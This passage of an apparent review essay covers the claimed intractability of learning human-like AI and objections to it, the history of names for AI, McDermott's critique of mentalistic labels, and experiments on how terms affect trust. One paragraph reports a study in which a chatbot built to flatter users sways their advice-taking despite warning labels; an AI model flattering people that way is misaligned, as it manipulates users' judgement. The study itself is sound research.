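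They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a perfect record of what people do in different situations. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that does a little better than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes up to n binary digits to describe. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that a person might show in that situation. If there are four possible behaviours and one of them is human-like, a behaviour picked at random has a 25% chance of being human-like. The margin above chance, ε(n), can be very small, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as situations get more complex. A margin of 1/n² would do, which is one hundredth of a percentage point when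 n is 100. Dr Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time.

The theorem is that this task is intractable, which in practice means that the work grows too fast with the size of the input for anyone to complete it. A method that needs n³ steps takes a million when the input size n is 100, but one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰.

The proof borrows a result by Shuichi Hirahara from 2022 about a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees examples of binary strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Hirahara proved that it is intractable to find out which. The argument then runs as follows:

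1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the examples from the puzzle, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run the method several times, and check each resulting program on new examples.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will find one that beats chance. If none exists, nothing it finds will.
5. So the method solves the puzzle quickly, which is impossible. Dr Ingenia therefore has no such method.

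Like most results of this kind, it assumes that certain hard problems have no fast solution, which nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

The hypothetical Dr Ingenia has better data and an easier target than any real engineer, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the problem real engineers face must be at least as hard. They predict that AI systems will look human-like in casual tests but fail rigorous ones, and will still be wrong in exponentially many situations however much they improve. They call such systems "decoys", and a psychologist who mistakes one for a model of the mind will end up with a distorted idea of people.

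### Whether the proof applies to human behaviour

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) objects mainly to step 2. The puzzle's examples can follow almost any pattern, including one designed to be unlearnable, while Dr Ingenia's examples come from people. A method could work on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle, and then step 5 would not follow.

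Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the proof depends on the examples being about people, so it would apply equally to labelled photographs. It would then imply that no computer can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, though computers have been able to do this since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

The proof establishes that no fast method can learn every pattern. This is a worst-case result, and computer scientists have known roughly as much since the 1980s. Real learning methods do well on some patterns because their design suits those patterns. For example, the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet detect the same small features all over a picture, which helps with photographs but would be useless for cracking a code. Whether any design suits human behaviour equally well is an open question that the theorem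 doesn't address.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes the worst cases. People can follow any algorithm if they have enough paper, so a complete record of what they do might contain patterns as hard to learn as any. Guerzhoy replies that the record would then include what they wrote on the paper, and these intermediate steps could make the pattern much easier to learn. If someone encrypts a message with a secret key, nobody can learn to predict the result without the key, but we learn little about minds from that.

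The theorem is also hard to apply to any actual system, because it describes how the work grows as situations become more complex but not how complex a situation must be before the work becomes too much. Dr Ingenia only has to beat chance, and Centaur does that easily for people whose data it wasn't trained on. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that a choice between two slot machines is a trivially simple situation. That may be so, but then we can't determine from the theorem alone whether a conversation is simple or complex in the relevant sense.

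Guerzhoy seems right that the theorem doesn't support the conclusion about human minds. He doesn't claim that learning from human data is tractable, and he accepts that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. The original paper also disputed that inevitability, and one can reject it without any theorem, because the burden of proof is on whoever claims it.

### Ability and likeness

AI has meanwhile become far more capable. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and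 Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The theorem by van Rooij and colleagues is about imitating human behaviour. A proof that had eluded mathematicians for over 160 years is not a sample of what people ordinarily do, so it doesn't refute their theorem. But it makes "decoy" misleading if readers take the word to mean that such systems only appear to do intellectual work.

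The proof also doesn't make Claude a better model of the mind. Almost everyone who has ever lived would fail to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so an accurate model of an ordinary person should fail too. Claude might still resemble a mathematician, but finding out would require comparing which approaches each tried, where each got stuck and what each did next. When Newell and Simon compared GPS with an engineering student in this way, they learned more from the steps than from the correct answer.

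### AI as a source of theory

Van Rooij and colleagues want cognitive scientists to keep AI but return it to what they regard as its older role, in which computer science gave psychologists concepts for building theories. They reject "makeism", their name for the belief that building a mind is possible and would be enough to explain it. Some makeists also believe that nobody can explain a mind without building one. Van Rooij and colleagues find traces of makeism in Simon's predictions from the 1950s.

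Their alternative uses computation to rule theories out. Suppose a psychologist proposes that shoppers consider every possible combination of 40 products and choose the best. There are more than a trillion combinations, so no shopper can consider them all. The psychologist has to revise the theory, and nobody needs to build an artificial shopper to see why. Newell and colleagues argued in much the same way in 1958 that people must search selectively.

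Computer science also shows how little behaviour reveals about mechanism. Many different methods for sorting a list produce the same sorted list, and a brain, a computer or a group of people could carry out any of them. Van Rooij and colleagues still allow simulations if researchers treat them as thought experiments about how something could work, not as evidence of how it does. They admit that progress this way will be slow.

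The intractability proof matters only for the stronger claim that trying to build human-like systems is futile. A psychologist could accept Guerzhoy's objection to the proof in full and still agree that a theory has to be computable in a reasonable time, or that Centaur's predictions don't explain anything.

A 2026 article by van Rooij and Guest makes both kinds of claim while warning psychologists about several traps. One is treating AI systems as minds, which they say leads to dehumanisation and shoddy science, for instance when researchers replace human participants with chatbots. Another is treating the systems as theories. They point out that prediction is not explanation, and that a system can perform a task without having the human ability the task was meant to measure. Centaur's 256 digits are a good illustration. Van Rooij and Guest also say that AI systems cannot scale up to human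 cognition, a claim that relies on the disputed proof.

The case against replacing participants doesn't depend on the proof either. Namazova and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Centaur by watching it play. Their conclusion could change if a later model plays as people do, whereas van Rooij and Guest would consider that model a more convincing decoy.

In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) goes further and redefines AI as any relationship in which a technology appears to take over some human mental work. An abacus qualifies, and so does an alarm clock, which replaced the people who woke others by knocking on their windows. Guest judges a technology by its effect on the people involved. A calculator is harmless to an adult who can already add, but it may stop a child from learning how. Guest also objects to giving psychological tests to neural networks, because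 doing so assumes that they have a psychology.

The definition is too broad to separate Centaur from a pocket calculator, a distinction most psychologists would want to make. Guest and van Rooij both work in a department of cognitive science and artificial intelligence, and like Binz and colleagues they want a say in what "AI" means, so the definition is not an attempt to avoid the name.

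## The words used for what machines do

Guest kept the term "artificial intelligence" but redefined it. More often, researchers have given their work another name. In a televised debate with Lighthill in 1973, McCarthy said that a neutral name such as Newell and Simon's "complex information processing" didn't identify their field, because anyone could reply that their own information was complex too. "Artificial intelligence" did identify the field, but it also raised expectations, and when those looked unlikely to be met, many computer scientists, too, wanted another name.

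### Computer scientists who dropped the name

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 discussion of how the boom in company and government spending on AI might end. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, described a worst case in which the big government programmes fail, companies lose interest and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. Everybody then "hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". McDermott didn't think this was likely, but something close to it happened within about five years.

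In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) recalls being advised not to use the term "artificial intelligence" on her job applications when she received her doctorate in 1990. The reason was the field's damaged reputation, not any doubt about whether machines can think.

Companies did much the same. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes how firms in the 1980s used "expert system" for almost any program that applied coded rules to a complicated process. In the 1990s they sold the same basic idea as "business logic". Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. But Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses, or that established AI staff moved to other areas in large numbers. The name seems to have been most risky for people who needed a grant, an investor or a first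 job.

"Machine learning" became the most successful alternative, although it didn't start as a euphemism. Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, used the phrase in 1959, and many researchers of the 1950s and 1960s already thought of their subject as machine learning or pattern recognition rather than part of AI. By the 1990s, according to Mitchell, people in machine learning were often quick to distinguish their discipline from the discredited field of AI. Some of the differences were real, since their methods came largely from statistics and they aimed at specific tasks.

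Neural network researchers also preferred "machine learning", or later "deep learning". Haigh attributes this partly to the stigma and partly to the dominance of symbolic researchers in the main AI association. As late as 2011, few machine learning specialists were interested when Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference, invited them onto its programme committee. So some engineers, like the connectionist psychologists, kept away from AI because they associated it with rules and symbols. Today machine learning usually counts as part of AI, and companies sell neural networks under either name.

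"Computational intelligence" had more limited success. From the early 1990s, engineers used it for neural networks, fuzzy logic (reasoning with degrees of truth) and methods modelled on evolution, all of which had little place in symbolic AI. David Poole, Alan Mackworth and Randy Goebel chose it for the whole field in a 1998 textbook. They explained that "artificial" suggests a fake, as in an artificial pearl, which was also Simon's complaint. But Poole and Mackworth put "Artificial Intelligence" in the title of their next textbook, in 2010. "Computational intelligence" survives mainly in engineering, where the professional body IEEE has a Computational Intelligence Society.

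### Names that claim more

Some of the other names imply a larger claim than "AI" does. Roger Schank, a co-founder of the Cognitive Science Society, started a company called Cognitive Systems in 1981. In *AI Meets Natural Stupidity Revisited*, Shwartz, who helped start the company, counts it among the first AI companies. AI was fashionable in 1981, so Schank had no obvious need to hide that the company worked on AI. The psychologist and computer scientist Pat Langley later used "cognitive systems" for research that returned to AI's early interest in general, humanlike reasoning.

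IBM's Watson program beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM described it as a first step into "cognitive systems, a new era of computing". IBM then called the business it built around Watson "cognitive computing", while another IBM group used the same phrase for chips modelled on the brain. Watson worked by finding phrases in its database that were statistically similar to the question. A cognitive modeller would want to know whether people answer quiz questions that way, but IBM could sell Watson without knowing. IBM has since gone back to calling its products AI.

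By the 2000s, "AI" covered so many programs for single tasks that people who still wanted a machine with the full range of human abilities needed another term. They adopted "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, and a 2007 book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin helped spread it. AGI is now a stated goal of several companies. OpenAI defines it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition based only on ability.

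Thilo Hagendorff proposed the term "machine psychology" in 2023 for studying language models with experiments designed for people. This approach reverses cognitive modelling, because the researcher uses psychology to learn about a program. A researcher can answer Guest's objection to such tests by treating the results as facts about behaviour only, but the name makes that limit harder to remember.

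### McDermott's test

Eight years before the panel, McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained about the names AI researchers gave to parts of their programs. He called them "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic is a name that reminds a programmer what a part does, and a wishful one describes what the programmer hopes it will do. Someone who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it carried out some part of understanding.

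He also objected to the names of whole programs. According to Shwartz in *Revisiting AI Meets Natural Stupidity*, one of these was the General Problem Solver, which turned out to be less general than its name suggested.

Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* repeats another of McDermott's examples, in which a program represents the idea that happiness is a state of mind. The test works like this:

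1. The program stores IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). To an English speaker this looks like a piece of knowledge about happiness.
2. The programmer replaces one name with a meaningless label, which gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073). McDermott thought this "looks much more dubious".
3. The programmer then replaces the other names in the same way, and the program stores G2(G1, G1073).
4. The program runs exactly as before. Suppose it has a rule that anything linked by G2 to G1073 can change from hour to hour. It can still conclude that G1 can change from hour to hour, because the rule only checks whether the labels match.

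Whatever seemed to disappear in steps 2 and 3 came from the reader, who knows what happiness is, and was never in the program. Harnad's imaginary learner with a Chinese dictionary is in a similar position, but McDermott mostly wanted programmers to stop fooling themselves.

The test can't show that a program lacks an ability, because a part can have a meaningless name and still do its job. Anatomists labelled the main visual area of the human brain "area 17", and people still see with it. A meaningless name only removes the unearned advantage of a suggestive one, so the programmer has to argue from what the part does. McDermott, who worked in AI, expected that people in other fields would turn out to "suffer from equally bad faults". The test is just as useful for a box labelled "memory" in a psychologist's diagram.

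### Four words with the names removed

The word "memory" is justified for some systems. Even if ACT-R's memory module were renamed M1, its activation equation would still predict how people slow down when a word belongs to many facts, so a psychologist has grounds for calling it "memory". A computer's memory chips show no such effect, and the word means only that they store things.

It's less obvious what "memory" should mean for a language model. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as something to test. In one experiment it draws on, people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and later remember a word that wasn't there, such as "sleep". In another, people take longer to recognize a fact when they have learned more facts about the same thing. A similar pattern of errors in a model could have a different cause, so the useful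 question is whether the model produces these effects in a form that an existing theory of human memory would predict.

"Attention" keeps less of its meaning. In many language models, each word has a list of numbers, which the network updates by mixing in numbers from other words. Suppose it is updating "it" in "the cup broke because it was thin", and that it gives "cup" a score of 3, "broke" 1 and "because" 0. To keep the sum short, ignore the other words. The network raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

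- "cup": 20.1 / 23.8 = 84%
- "broke": 2.7 / 23.8 = 11%
- "because": 1 / 23.8 = 4%

In a neural network, "attention" means weighting the numbers that represent each word and averaging them, so "weighted averaging" describes the whole procedure. In psychology, attention means giving priority to whatever is relevant to what a person is doing. Someone who follows one conversation at a party therefore misses most of the others. The arithmetic implies no such loss, and a network can compute many of these averages at once. In both senses, some inputs count for more than others, but an engineer who expected further similarities would have to look for them separately.

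"Understanding" appears in the names of tests as well as programs. Mitchell mentions a set of language tasks called the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When a Microsoft program beat the human score, a headline read "Microsoft's AI model has outperformed humans in natural-language understanding". With McDermott's label, it would have read that the model had outperformed humans on G0034, and readers would have asked what that was. The test was a limited set of tasks, and Mitchell points out that programs can do well on many such tests through statistical shortcuts. She also wrote in 2021 that machines were far from matching the general abilities these tests are named after. Language models have improved greatly since then, so that part of her argument is out of date.

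"Hallucination" misleads in a different way, because it names a failure in which a person perceives something that isn't there. A language model that invents a court case produces a likely continuation of the text, by the same procedure it uses when the case is real, so it has not misperceived anything. "Unsupported statement" gives engineers the information they need without suggesting that the model normally perceives the facts and has briefly lapsed. Some psychologists prefer "confabulation", the word for what patients do when they fill gaps in their memory with sincere inventions. It fits the behaviour better, but it is also borrowed from human psychology, and whether a model can be sincere would have to be tested separately.

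### Borrowing in both directions

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the neuroscientist Anna Christina Nobre argue that AI and the sciences of the mind borrow terms from each other. A new science has no vocabulary, so it takes words from older ones, and the words keep their old associations. AI took "learning", "neuron", "memory" and "attention" from the study of people and animals. Psychology and neuroscience took "encoding", "channel", "capacity", "circuit" and "information processing" from engineers. Neisser objected to comparing programs with people in 1963, but in the 1967 book that gave cognitive psychology its name, he compared the psychologist's task to discovering how someone had programmed a computer.

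This exchange of words can make machines and brains sound alike before anyone has compared them. If an engineer reports that a network "remembers" a face and a neuroscientist reports that a brain area "stores and retrieves" it, the resemblance may come from the words. Floridi and Nobre think that AI researchers end up describing machines as if they had minds, while brain scientists reduce minds to calculation. The complaint about brain science is harder to sustain, because a borrowed word such as ACT-R's "retrieval" does little harm when it comes with testable predictions.

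Floridi and Nobre don't expect anyone to reform the language, but they hope its terms will become harmless, as "horsepower" did. James Watt wanted to sell steam engines to people who used horses. He worked out that a horse could lift 33,000 pounds by one foot in a minute, and made that the unit. People now use the word without thinking that an engine is like a horse. But "horsepower" became harmless because Watt defined it exactly from the start, and no one has a comparable definition of "understanding".

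The linguist Emily Bender traces the borrowing further back in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 encyclopedia article. Descartes described the nerves in terms of hydraulic machinery, and Herbert Spencer compared the nervous system to a piano. Twentieth-century scientists compared it to telephone wiring and then to computers. This history is a reason not to treat the computer comparison as fact just because it is familiar, though it doesn't show that the comparison is wrong.

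### Whether to keep the mental words

Emily Bender objects mainly to the name "artificial intelligence", which she argues has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, or supposedly pick out criminals from photographs of their faces. Grouping them under one name lets sellers use the fluency of chatbots to make the other programs look credible.

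Bender uses ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, to explain the effect of fluency. ELIZA used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions, so that "You hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you?" Even so, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. According to Bender, people make sense of language by automatically imagining what its author meant, even when a program produced the words.

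The argument works well against the program that judges faces, since a good chatbot is no evidence that anyone can detect criminals from photographs. Needham had made a similar complaint in 1973. The argument is weaker where Emily Bender describes the systems as all separate and built for particular purposes, because a single language model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems. Van Rooij and colleagues want cognitive scientists to reclaim the term, but Bender doubts that they can while companies use it to advertise machines that match or exceed people.

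Defenders of mental words are usually defending their use for particular machines, not as the name of a field. Dennett argued that someone playing against a chess computer can't follow its instructions one by one, but can often predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. In his view, the success of these predictions justifies the words. McCarthy argued in 1979 that one could even ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, such as the belief that the room is too cold. Searle ridiculed this. Mental words save effort in describing a chess program, whose mechanism would take a book to explain, but not a thermostat, whose mechanism takes one sentence.

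Mitchell considers a weaker defence, that the words are shorthand and experts know what they stand for. She replies that shorthand misleads the public and can also shape how experts think. One of her examples is David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo and said that it only "thought it would win" towards the end of a match. AlphaGo calculated its chance of winning after each move, so "thought" was a fair summary of that number, though it would be misleading if a listener concluded that AlphaGo also had feelings, such as relief.

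Dennett's defence therefore justifies using a word only as far as predictions made with it have held up, which is close to what McDermott asked for. It doesn't answer Emily Bender's objection, but it doesn't need to, because a person could refuse to call any product AI and still warn a friend that the chess program "wants" her queen.

### Experiments that changed only the name

Much of this dispute depends on the assumption that names change what people believe about machines. Emily Tucker, who directs a centre on privacy and technology at Georgetown Law, announced plans in 2022 to stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" because they might lead the public to overestimate the technology. Researchers can test whether names have that effect.

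In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues gave each of 397 people one of ten terms, with no description of any system, and asked them to rate what the term referred to. The choice of term accounted for much of the variation in their ratings.

| Property that people rated | Variation explained by the term |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44% |
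| Tangibility | 36% |
| Competence | 18% |
| Controllability | 14% |
| Human-likeness | 14% |
| Complexity | 11% |

People rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms, and as more competent than "machine learning", "algorithm" or "sophisticated statistical model". Some of the variation is reasonable, since a robot is easier to picture than a statistical model. But the term made no significant difference when the same people judged whether the technology would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The ratings for the other terms were all within 0.14 points of the rating for "artificial intelligence" on a five-point scale.

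In a second study, 622 people were given a short story about an employee called Chris. Either a manager or a system with one of six names assigned Chris maintenance work or evaluated his phone calls with customers. When the task was evaluation, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues describe these differences as overall effects, but their regression estimated them only for the evaluation task. When the task was assigning work, the "sophisticated statistical model" got the lowest ratings for both trust and fairness, so a technical name evidently doesn't reliably reassure people.

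The stories came from an earlier experiment by Min Kyung Lee, who had called the system an "algorithm" and found no significant difference in trust between it and a manager when it assigned work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but a different one with the other four names, which included "algorithm". They concluded that the choice of a word could decide whether a study confirms an earlier one. That may be so, but wording can't explain why their result for "algorithm" differed from Lee's. The difference could be due to chance, since they had only about 45 people for each combination of name and task.

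In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), including Emily Bender, tested how the whole description of a product affects trust. They avoided "AI" in their own text because they found that discussions become clearer when people talk about automating specific tasks. They invented eight pairs of products and showed 954 people one product of each pair described in human-like language and the other in plain language. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product with the human-like description. In the first of the two studies, words such as "know" and "decide" had a modest effect, and people chose the product described that way for their own use in 363 of 642 choices, or 57%. In general, though, the kind of product mattered more than the language. These results are some evidence against the view that human-like wording reliably creates trust, but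 a choice between two short advertisements may not predict how people treat a chatbot after months of use.

Labels with a clearer meaning also have small effects. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) compared trust in texts written by people and by a language model, under both true and false labels. The label "AI" lowered average trust from 3.67 to 3.56 for the human texts and from 3.92 to 3.78 for the model's texts. People trusted the model's texts more under either label, so the text had a larger effect than the label.

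In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. Some saw a warning that it was sycophantic. The warning slightly lowered their trust in its moral judgement, by 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. They also felt just as well understood as people who saw no label. If an explicit warning does so little, changing the name from "AI" to "probabilistic automation" probably wouldn't do much more.

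Opinions can also change a lot while the name stays the same. Cheng (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected over 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over 12 months and found that the human-likeness implied by the metaphors rose by 34%. People were already calling it AI when the study began, so the cause was probably the chatbots they were using or hearing about.
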